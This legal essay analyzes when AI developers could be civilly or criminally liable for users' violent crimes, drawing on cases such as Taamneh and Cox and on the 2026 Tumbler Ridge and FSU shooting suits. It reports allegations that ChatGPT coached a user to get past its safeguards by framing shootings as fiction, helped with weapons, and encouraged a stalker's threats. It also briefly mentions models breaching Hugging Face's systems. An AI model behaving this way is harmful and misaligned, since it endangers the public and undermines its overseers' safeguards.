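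### Terrorists, cartels and music pirates

In 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS murdered 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal antiterrorism law, alleging that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money and did too little to stop it. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled for the companies. Aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. Judges weigh the defendant's help and state of mind together, so a defendant who helped only slightly must have had a more culpable state of mind to be liable. The family's claim was weak on both counts. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, and the family did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. The family mostly complained that the companies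 had failed to act, but could not identify any duty requiring them to cut off customers who used the platforms for illegal ends.

*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) was also unanimous. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling guns to traffickers for drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, so Mexico tried to show that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the illegal sales. Justice Elena Kagan found that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted, or shown that they treated lawbreaking dealers any differently from other dealers. She considered their failure to police the dealers to be indifference rather than assistance.

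Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales* (1943), in which a mail-order drug company sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, when a typical doctor needed a few hundred a year. The company had encouraged bulk buying with discounts, and federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy. Knowledge alone was still not enough, but the way the company dealt with one suspicious customer was good evidence of its intent.

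The most recent decision, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), concerned an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement while cutting off hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed in March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. According to *U.S. Supreme Court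 Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), the majority "seemingly rejected" an older standard under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but thought the majority had narrowed liability too much. Under its rule, she wrote, a provider would not be liable even for serving a customer who explained that a competitor had cut him off for piracy. She would let courts infer intent from knowledge that is nearly certain. For example, a court could find that someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody intended to aid the shooting, even if they did not want it to happen.

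This inference could go too far when applied to a product with many users. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and one in a million will use it this year to prepare a serious assault. The developer should expect about 100 assaults and can be practically certain of at least one. If that certainty amounted to intent, every large developer and every telephone company would intend violence. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* avoids this result by limiting the inference to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim or to someone in a small, localized group.

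*Cox* concerns only copyright, while most lawsuits over violence by chatbot users rely on state tort law. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* interpreted federal statutes, but they drew on general principles that state judges also use. Some laws are less demanding. In a California civil case, a defendant can be liable for aiding and abetting if it knew that a specific wrong was being or would be committed and substantially assisted it. New York has a separate crime of facilitation, which applies when a person believes they are probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime, and the help does aid that person in committing a felony. In England, it is an offense to do something capable of assisting a crime while believing that the crime will be committed and that the act will assist it, although a defendant can argue that acting was reasonable.

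The *Taamneh* Court treated recommendation algorithms as infrastructure that handled everyone's content alike, but a chatbot composes a new answer for each user. If a chatbot corrects an attacker's plan, it has assisted the attack more directly than a website that hosts a propaganda video. This would help a plaintiff prove substantial assistance, but not that anyone at the company knew about the plan or wanted it to succeed.

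### Backpage and FedEx

Just Security compares two prosecutions in which companies had ample warning that criminals were using their services. One involved Backpage, a classified advertising website that the Justice Department described as the leading online forum for prostitution ads. According to prosecutors, employees deleted explicit offers of sex for money from ads before publishing them, coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators, and capped the number of alerts the company sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Backpage also pursued more of this business after its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty. In 2023, a jury convicted two other executives of facilitating prostitution and a co-founder, Michael Lacey, of one count of money laundering.

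In *Heredia*, Judge Kleinfeld used FedEx as an example of an ordinary business that a broad willful blindness rule might make guilty of a felony. In 2014, prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to distribute drugs for illegal online pharmacies. They alleged that drug enforcement officials, regulators and members of Congress had warned FedEx, and that it kept shipping for some pharmacies after learning that their owners had been arrested. FedEx said it had repeatedly asked the government for a list of illegal pharmacies and never received one. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial without explaining why. The trial judge had just asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who dealt with FedEx regularly but had never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies.

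Ignoring such warnings is still risky even though the FedEx prosecution collapsed, since its competitor UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. But prosecutors need evidence like that against Backpage, whose staff gave detailed help that was useful mainly to people selling illegal services, and which built its business around them. FedEx gave criminals the same service as everyone else. An AI developer would resemble Backpage if it advertised a model without refusals on a forum for hackers, or if its support staff taught a customer how to reword requests that the safeguards had blocked. A developer that sells the same general-purpose chatbot to everybody is much more like FedEx, even if it has read many news reports about misuse.

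### General knowledge, a known account, and choosing not to look

A developer can know that some users misuse its model without knowing who they are. It can also know that a particular account is probably planning harm, or avoid learning about particular accounts. YouTube's copyright dispute with Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, shows how much these differences can matter.

Viacom sued YouTube in 2007 over about 79,000 video clips. YouTube relied on a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. The main condition here was removing infringing material once the website knew about it. YouTube's own employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of video streams contained copyrighted material. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that this general knowledge did not disqualify YouTube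 from protection, because the condition referred to specific clips. It added that a court could treat a website that was willfully blind to specific clips as knowing about them. But the statute imposed no duty to monitor, so merely failing to search for unknown clips was not willful blindness. The trial judge then found no evidence that YouTube had avoided learning about specific clips and ruled in its favor. The companies settled in 2014.

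Suppose an investigator at an AI company opens a flagged conversation, sees that a user has named a school and a date, and closes the file because company policy would require a call to the police if she read further. Under *Viacom*'s reasoning, she is willfully blind to what that user is planning. A company that never built a system for flagging accounts is not willfully blind, because it has no suspicion about any particular account. A messaging service that encrypts conversations so that it cannot read them is not willfully blind either. It has chosen to learn less about crimes to protect its customers' privacy, and it has no belief about what any one conversation contains.

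Willful blindness is also less useful to a plaintiff here than in a drug courier case. It can substitute for proof of knowledge, but aiding and abetting usually requires intent as well. Even if a jury treated the investigator as knowing of the planned attack, it would still have to decide whether she or her company meant to help.

| What the developer knows | Aiding and abetting | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
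| Some users misuse the model, but not which ones | Almost never, unless the developer encourages misuse or designs the model for it | Possible if reasonable safeguards would have prevented the harm |
| A particular account is probably planning a crime | Possible if the developer goes on helping that user, but most courts also require intent | Easier to prove, because the danger was specific |
| Very little, because it avoided learning about an account it suspected | Willful blindness can supply the knowledge but not the intent | Possible, because it should have looked |

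Congress requires online providers to report one kind of misuse. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, a provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Providers that knowingly and willfully fail to do so face fines of up to $1 million. The statute expressly does not require them to monitor users or search for the material. One reason is that courts might treat companies forced to search as agents of the government under the Fourth Amendment and exclude evidence they found without a warrant. Many large companies search voluntarily, but a provider's legal duty to report starts only when it finds something. Federal law imposes no comparable general duty to report a planned shooting.

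### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then shot dead five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The resulting lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators judged Van Rootselaar's conversations to be a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI banned her account but did not contact the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town for not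 alerting the police.

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April for negligence and for aiding and abetting the shooting. Thirty people who were at the school filed similar suits in September and also alleged that public relations officials, including Chris Lehane, had overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision and denied that public relations played any part in it. British Columbia's government sued on September 21, arguing that one phone call could have prevented the attack, as Owen (2026) reported in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

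In a motion that became public on December 7, OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It denied having the "special duty" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). That duty comes from *Tarasoff* (1976), in which a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim because of their special relationship with the patient. Without such a relationship, people generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crimes.

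The plaintiffs can avoid much of this argument if ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely, because a company has a general duty to take care not to injure people through its own conduct. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fictional, and that it praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and suggested improvements. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that her use fell by over 90% after she complained about newer versions of the model.

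The number of refusals suggests that the safeguards often worked, but a plaintiff could ask why a user who was refused so many times did not get more attention from employees, especially if many of the refusals were on her second account. A refusal by the model does not show that any employee knew about the request, but it may show that the company could easily have found out.

The aiding and abetting claim is stronger than the one in *Taamneh* because OpenAI's staff had reviewed this particular user, and ChatGPT allegedly advised her on weapons. It still faces serious difficulties. OpenAI banned the account it knew about, and the *Cox* majority treated warnings and suspensions as evidence that a company was discouraging misuse. ChatGPT's alleged advice on evading its safeguards resembles the coaching at Backpage, but Backpage's employees coached users knowingly. If OpenAI did not know about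 the second account, it is hard to see how it knowingly assisted the person using it. Negligence fits the allegations better because the plaintiffs would only have to show that a careful company would have called the police, looked for a second account or built a safer model, and that this would probably have prevented the shooting.

OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It says the case raises local questions about policing, mental health treatment and firearms, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Both requests were pending in early December. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of court filings that quote the conversations, with narrow redactions for weapons advice and references to other people.

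Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, applies to ChatGPT. The finding could matter outside the case because § 2258A covers providers of the same categories of service. If a chatbot falls outside those categories, its developer may have no duty under § 2258A to report even child abuse material it finds.

### The account that OpenAI restored

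In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), she says ChatGPT wrote false clinical reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She also says it encouraged him to send her death threats.

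Her complaint describes two warnings. In August 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. The next day, a human reviewer concluded that the suspension was a mistake, although the chat logs allegedly contained the names of people he was targeting. The woman also says OpenAI failed to act on a notice of abuse she sent. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, and a mental health facility later released him because of what the complaint calls a procedural failure by the state.

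OpenAI says it first learned of the situation on April 8 and locked the man out that day. The woman sued on April 9. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to give her lawyers the man's chat logs and to keep the account locked until May 6, when the judge was due to consider a longer order. The order protected her while the case continued but did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

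The two accounts of what OpenAI knew may both be partly true. A reviewer could have read the logs in August without realizing that the woman was in danger, and the managers who acted in April might not have known about that review. But if the logs did name the man's targets, a jury would want to know how the reviewer interpreted them. The stalking allegations differ from those about Tumbler Ridge because OpenAI allegedly restored a dangerous user's access, whereas it had banned Van Rootselaar, who evaded the ban.

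### Negligence and negligent entrustment

Restoring a dangerous user's access is similar to negligent entrustment, a tort that usually involves cars and guns. A person commits it by supplying something to someone they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. In 1997, the Florida Supreme Court held that Kmart could be liable for selling a rifle to a man so drunk that the clerk had to complete his paperwork. The man shot his former girlfriend and left her paralyzed. Liability did not require the clerk to know or intend that the buyer would shoot anyone.

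"Reason to know" is a lower standard than knowledge, but it does not usually require the supplier to investigate. It depends on what a reasonable person would infer from the facts the supplier already had. If the chat logs in the stalking case named the man's targets, the reviewer who restored his account arguably had the necessary facts. The argument is harder to make about the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI says it did not know whose it was. The plaintiffs would need evidence that the company already had information linking the two accounts, such as a shared telephone number. OpenAI could also object that courts developed the tort for physical objects and that a chatbot account is a service.

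Ordinary negligence also covers facts that a careful company would have discovered, and it applies to services as well as objects. But a plaintiff must still establish a duty and prove that the company's carelessness caused the injury. Causation can be difficult to prove if the user could easily have opened another account or switched to a competitor. A company may also have a reasonable explanation for not reporting a user. If 10,000 users a year write about shooting people and two of them mean it, reporting them all to the police would expose thousands of novelists and troubled teenagers to investigation and might make the two real threats harder to find. That risk justifies investigating before reporting, but it is a poor reason to ignore investigators who have already concluded that a threat is credible.

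### Company C's unread reports

Company C publishes an address for reporting misuse, but nobody reads the messages sent there. Suppose that a month before the attack, an outside researcher sent one identifying the user, with screenshots of his questions about growing a pathogen.

Company C did not aid and abet the attack. None of its employees knew about the user, treated him differently from other customers or wanted him to succeed. In *Cox*, the provider received far more reports than Company C, responded to many of them and still won. Company C did much less than Cox to stop misuse, but its inaction suggests indifference rather than an intent to help. Its model gave the user real assistance, but that does not make the company an aider and abettor, because nobody there intended the model to assist him.

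Negligent entrustment depends on whether Company C had the information in the message. The company could argue that it cannot infer anything from an email no employee has opened. The plaintiff could reply by analogy with commercial law, which generally treats a notice as received once it reaches the place a business has designated for such notices. A company that invites reports and then leaves them unopened has a weak excuse for not knowing what they say. But the commercial rule developed for matters such as canceled contracts, and a court might not extend it to a warning about a crime.

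Company C is most likely to be liable for ordinary negligence. Any careful developer would have assigned somebody to read the reports, at little cost. The published address adds to the company's legal risk. Under American tort law, people who undertake to protect others, even without a duty to do so, can be liable for doing it carelessly when somebody relies on them. The unread inbox may have been worse than having none if the researcher would have called the police had the company not invited reports.

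The victims would also have to prove that reading the message would have prevented the attack. Their case against the company would be much stronger if the user was still asking the model questions every day when the researcher wrote. If he already had everything he needed from it by then, banning him would have achieved little, although a prompt call to the police might still have stopped him.

### Models that anyone can download

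A developer can learn about a particular user only if it can see what that user does. Just Security distinguishes companies that only create a model from those that also operate it and can monitor conversations. A developer that publishes the weights has no account to flag or ban, and usually no name to give the police. It may hear from a journalist that someone used its model to plan an attack, but it cannot check the conversation or prevent another.

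Two of the arguments against Company C therefore mostly fail. It cannot be willfully blind to a user it has no reason to suspect, or negligently entrust a model to a stranger who downloaded it from a public website. Aiding and abetting liability is also unlikely. Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that open-source contributors are not criminally liable unless they specifically intend to assist a crime. He was speaking about digital assets, but described the law as "technology neutral".

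The developer could still be sued for ordinary negligence over its decision to publish the model. It knew that it would lose the ability to detect misuse, so a court could ask whether its tests justified releasing the model anyway. If the tests showed that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer cannot excuse itself by saying that it didn't know which novice would download it.

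A developer that already suspects a particular customer is in a different position. Suppose its monitors flag a laboratory that keeps asking how to make a pathogen more contagious, and a sales manager who has read the alert offers the laboratory a private copy of the model that keeps no logs. The developer would know less about what the laboratory did next, but the offer would be strong evidence that the manager had deliberately avoided finding out. The offer would also be special treatment of a suspicious customer, which neither Twitter nor Cox had given anyone.

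## Criminal prosecution of companies and executives

Aiding and abetting usually requires proof that the defendant wanted the crime to succeed, and prosecutors are unlikely to find evidence of that intent at an AI company. Several homicide and endangerment offenses, however, require only recklessness or gross negligence. These offenses concern the company's own conduct, such as releasing a model without safeguards, so a prosecutor does not have to show that anyone there shared the attacker's aim.

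### Offenses that do not require intent

| Offense | Fault | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter (*Model Penal Code* § 210.3) | Recklessness | Someone dies |
| Negligent homicide (§ 210.4) | Negligence, including a gross deviation from reasonable care | Someone dies |
| Recklessly endangering another person (§ 211.2) | Recklessness | The conduct puts, or may put, someone in danger of death or serious injury |
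| Causing catastrophe (§ 220.2) | Recklessness, with a heavier penalty for knowledge or purpose | Widespread injury or damage |
| Risking catastrophe (§ 220.2) | Recklessness | A risk of catastrophe |
| Corporate manslaughter (England) | Conduct far below what can reasonably be expected | Someone dies |

Suppose one of the people poisoned with the help of Company B's model dies. To convict an executive of manslaughter under the Code, a prosecutor must prove that the executive was reckless about the risk of death and that the release caused the death. A jury could readily find recklessness, but causation is harder to prove because the user chose to attack.

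California's version, involuntary manslaughter, requires criminal negligence, which courts judge by what a reasonable person would have realized. A prosecutor there could win convictions of Company B's executives without proving that they understood the result. The charge, like the Code's negligent homicide, could also apply to Company D, where nobody thought of biological weapons.

Reckless endangerment avoids the problem of causation because nobody has to be hurt. In principle, Company B's executives could commit it on the day they release the model. A prosecutor would have to prove that the release may have put people in danger of death or serious injury and that the executives knew it. But prosecutors mostly use the offense for immediate dangers, such as firing a gun near a crowd, and applying it to a 0.1% chance of a later attack would extend it beyond its usual use. California has no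 general offense of this kind.

Section 220.2 looks better suited to a model that helps with weapons. It covers catastrophes caused by explosion, fire, flood, poison gas and similar forces, or "by any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". A prosecutor would have to prove that Company B recklessly caused such a catastrophe or, for the lesser offense, recklessly created a risk of one while using one of these means. Company B could reply that software is not a physical force or substance like those listed, and that the user, not the company, employed the pathogen.

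Pennsylvania, one of the few states with a version of this section, has applied it to a business that stayed open despite warnings. In 2000, a Philadelphia pier collapsed under a nightclub and killed three women. Prosecutors alleged that the pier's owner and the club's operator had known it was failing, and the state's supreme court allowed a charge of risking a catastrophe to proceed. The decision supports bringing this charge against a company that keeps a dangerous operation running. But unlike harm from the criminal misuse of an AI model, the collapse did not require a third party to commit a crime.

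In England, a company commits corporate manslaughter if the way it manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. Senior managers must have played a substantial part in the breach. Company B's executives took the decision, so this element would be easy to prove. It is doubtful that Company B owed the victim a duty of care, because English judges seldom require a business to protect strangers from its customers' crimes. The victim must also have suffered the fatal harm in the United Kingdom or one of a few connected places, such as a British ship. The offense applies only to organizations, so prosecutors would have to charge the executives separately with gross negligence manslaughter.

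### Ford, Uber, Knoller and PG&E

In August 1978, a van hit a Ford Pinto from behind on an Indiana highway, and three teenagers died when the car caught fire. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide. According to Just Security, they argued that executives knew about a flaw in the fuel tank's design and disregarded it to save money. A jury acquitted the company in 1980.

The acquittal was due largely to circumstances that another case might not share. Indiana's law had covered Ford's failure to act for only 41 days before the crash, so prosecutors had to prove that Ford was reckless in failing to fix the car or warn its owners during those 41 days. Ford had already announced a recall. The judge kept many of Ford's internal documents from the jury, and the company argued that the van was going so fast that any comparable small car would have burned.

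In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Five days before the crash, a manager had emailed executives that the test cars were routinely in accidents and that some backup drivers seemed poorly trained. A county prosecutor nonetheless found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave almost no explanation. Another prosecutor charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show and later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

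In *People v. Knoller*, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her two very large dogs killed a neighbor in 2001. She and her husband kept the dogs in their San Francisco apartment. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other animals about 30 times, and neighbors and professionals had advised Knoller to muzzle and train them. She admitted she was not strong enough to hold them, but she kept walking them through the building unmuzzled.

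The trial judge held that murder required awareness of a high probability of death, while the appeals court thought awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough. In 2007, the California Supreme Court chose a standard between the two, requiring that the defendant be aware that her conduct endangers another person's life. The trial court then reinstated the murder conviction.

Just Security infers from *Knoller* that an AI developer would probably face criminal liability only if it ignored repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm. That reasonably describes what murder might require, but it overstates what prosecutors must prove for lesser charges. The same jury convicted Knoller's husband of involuntary manslaughter, although he was not there when the dogs attacked.

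The clearest corporate conviction is of PG&E, the California utility that a jury had already convicted of pipeline safety violations after the San Bruno explosion. In November 2018, a worn hook broke on a nearly century-old PG&E transmission tower. A live wire came loose and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Nobody had climbed the tower to inspect it since at least 2001. In June 2020, the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire, but prosecutors charged no individuals.

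The plea is weaker evidence than a verdict would have been. PG&E was in bankruptcy and had to exit by the end of that month to join a state fund for wildfire costs, so it had a strong reason to settle everything quickly. Prosecutors also had to prove only criminal negligence, while Indiana's prosecutors had to prove that Ford was reckless.

The specificity of the warnings helps explain these outcomes. Knoller had seen her own dogs attack, whereas the Uber manager's email described a careless operation but not the fault that killed Herzberg. The role of other people in the deaths seems to have mattered at least as much. PG&E's wire and Knoller's dogs killed people without an intervening decision by anyone else, while a van driver hit the Pinto and a distracted backup driver sat behind the wheel in Tempe. Company B had a specific warning, and it had an easy precaution available if it could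 have added classifiers in two weeks. But a deliberate criminal, rather than a merely careless driver, came between its conduct and the harm.

### Convicting an executive because of their position

Courts can sometimes convict executives who neither took part in a violation nor knew of it. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found evidence of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to Park. They found more when they returned in March 1972. Park said he had relied on subordinates to deal with the problem. A jury convicted him of five misdemeanors under the federal food and drug law, and the judge fined him $250.

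In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. An executive can defend against such a charge by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

Under the responsible-corporate-officer doctrine, executives would gain no advantage from ignorance. Company C's chief executive could not avoid liability by saying that nobody had told her about the unread reports, because she had the power to assign someone to read them. But the doctrine only helps prosecutors enforce a statute that already requires no proof of knowledge, and courts have mostly confined it to laws protecting public health and safety. Prosecutors would still have to prove fault in a manslaughter case. Congress has passed no comparable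 statute making it a crime to release an unsafe AI model.

Penalties under the doctrine are usually light, though some have been heavier than Park's. In 2007, three executives of the maker of OxyContin pleaded guilty as responsible officers to misdemeanors over the drug's misleading marketing. They paid $34.5 million between them and avoided prison. Two egg producers were each sentenced to three months in prison after their company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, and an appeals court upheld the sentences.

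### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, with murder and said they would seek the death penalty. News4JAX (2026), citing the State Attorney's Office, reported that Ikner had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT over more than a year.

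Most of the messages were about other things, including loneliness, religion, exercise and video games. WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) describes transcripts in which Ikner asked in March 2025 about terrorism and earlier school shootings. In April he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university and whether three or more victims would attract attention. ChatGPT replied that such a shooting would almost certainly receive national coverage. He then asked about shotguns and Glock pistols, how their safeties worked, and when the student union was busiest.

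According to WLRN (2026), ChatGPT listed the union's most crowded hours for him as 11:30 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. and, three minutes before he began shooting at 11:57 a.m., gave him instructions for releasing his shotgun's safety.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on April 9, 2026, and a criminal investigation on April 21. His theory rests on a Florida law that makes anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as responsible as the person who commits it. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder."

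A person who had read the questions about victims and publicity would have had reason to suspect the purpose of the later ones. But ChatGPT is not a legal person, so prosecutors must show that a human being at OpenAI had the required state of mind. Uthmeier acknowledged that he did not know whether the company was criminally liable. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) quotes him as saying investigators would examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". What someone should have done is a question of negligence, which is not enough for aiding and abetting.

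Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on cooperating with police and reporting crimes. The request covered March 2024 to April 2026 and included the dates of any changes. They also asked for organizational charts from three dates, a list of everyone working on ChatGPT, and the company's public statements about the shooting. Prosecutors could use these records to identify the people responsible for handling threats and to check whether the company followed its own rules. The records would reveal less about what those people thought, because the published list does not include internal messages, test results or any employee's review of Ikner's account.

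OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available on the internet and had not encouraged illegal activity (Schneider 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She said that after the shooting, the company had approached the police with information about the account. In a related civil case, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

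In *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, the lawyers Ramsden and Loring (2026) think a case could succeed if the developer intended to facilitate wrongdoing, knew that criminal use was likely, or consciously ignored clear risks. The last two fit poorly with aiding and abetting but better with Florida's offense of manslaughter by culpable negligence, which requires reckless disregard for human life. Prosecutors would then look for evidence that employees had warned that ChatGPT was answering would-be attackers and that managers had declined to fix it. Without such a warning, OpenAI's position would be closer to Company C's than to Company B's.

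On September 8, Uthmeier proposed a law imposing criminal penalties on companies whose AI systems contribute to crimes. It would apply to companies that own, control or distribute such a system, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. Penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reported that his office did not say what level of knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reported that nobody had yet drafted the bill.

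The proposal leaves out its most important part, the level of fault prosecutors would have to prove. A law that required proof of intent would add little to the existing rule on aiding and abetting, while under a law that required no proof of the company's state of mind, prosecutors could convict a developer whose well-tested safeguards had failed once. Neither version could apply to the 2025 shooting, because the US Constitution forbids punishing conduct that was not a crime when it occurred.

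Florida's legislature will not consider a bill before its regular session in March 2027 unless someone calls a special session, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The criminal investigation was still open in September and had expanded to include the killing of two University of South Florida students. Prosecutors had announced no charges against OpenAI by late September, when *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reported a new step in the state's separate civil suit.

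### A crime of failing to prevent harm

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes an offense that would not depend on anyone's state of mind. Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer who worked on Australia's workplace manslaughter laws, models it on the British offense of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Using the system inside the company would count as deployment. The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

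Slabe calls this, in substance, a negligence offense with the burden of persuasion reversed. It would make Companies A, C and D easier to prosecute because, whatever their managers knew, each company would have to justify canceling an evaluation, ignoring reports or never testing for a danger that its rivals tested for.

The argument for criminal law is that damages only transfer money between two parties, and sometimes nobody sues. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage. A conviction would publicly condemn the conduct, and a court could order the company to withdraw a model or build a compliance program under supervision. Slabe also rejects criminal liability that allows no defense, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation.

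The Hugging Face incident suits this offense well because no user chose to attack. When a user does, the defendant can argue that the user's free choice caused the harm. The House of Lords accepted a similar argument in 2007, when it quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for a friend, reasoning that the friend had freely chosen to inject it. New Jersey's criminal code allows jurors to find that a result was too "dependent on another's volitional act" for the defendant to be fairly held responsible.

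American courts sometimes convict one person for failing to prevent another's deliberate killing. In 2024, two Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their son shot and killed four students with a gun his father had bought him. On the morning of the shooting, the school had shown them his drawing of a gun and a bleeding body, and they did not take him home. An appeals court had already ruled that a deliberate attack need not break the chain of causation if it was reasonably foreseeable. However, the Crumbleys were responsible for one child whose condition they had seen for themselves, while a developer may have millions of adult users it has never met.

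Causation also depends on how much the model contributed. OpenAI argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A student could have learned when his own student union was busy by walking past it, so prosecutors might struggle to show that the chatbot's answer made any difference. Company B could not make this argument, because its own evaluation had compared the model with an internet search. Slabe's proposal does not settle how much the AI system must contribute. The offense first requires that the system "caused" the harm, but the essay later refers to harm that it caused or "materially contributed to", which would be much easier to prove against a chatbot.

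Companies could also object that a criminal law must give fair notice of what it forbids, and that nobody can know in advance which precautions a jury will find reasonable. The objection has some force while testing methods change every few months. But American courts have long accepted manslaughter and criminal negligence laws, which also require people to guess how a jury will judge their care. The objection is weakest where a company wrote the standard itself, as Company B did, because its executives could hardly say they lacked notice of what their own framework required. Legislators could help other companies by listing precautions that count as reasonable.

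The penalties may be too small to change behavior. Ford risked a fine of only $30,000 in Indiana, although its lawyers took the case very seriously because a conviction would have damaged its reputation and helped people suing it. PG&E paid about $3.5 million for the Camp Fire deaths, which was the maximum fine and less than two hours of its revenue. A legislature can solve this by tying fines to a company's revenue or to the loss it caused. Federal law already allows fines of up to twice the gain or loss from a crime, and TD Bank paid about $1.8 billion in 2024 when it pleaded guilty to offenses that included failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program.

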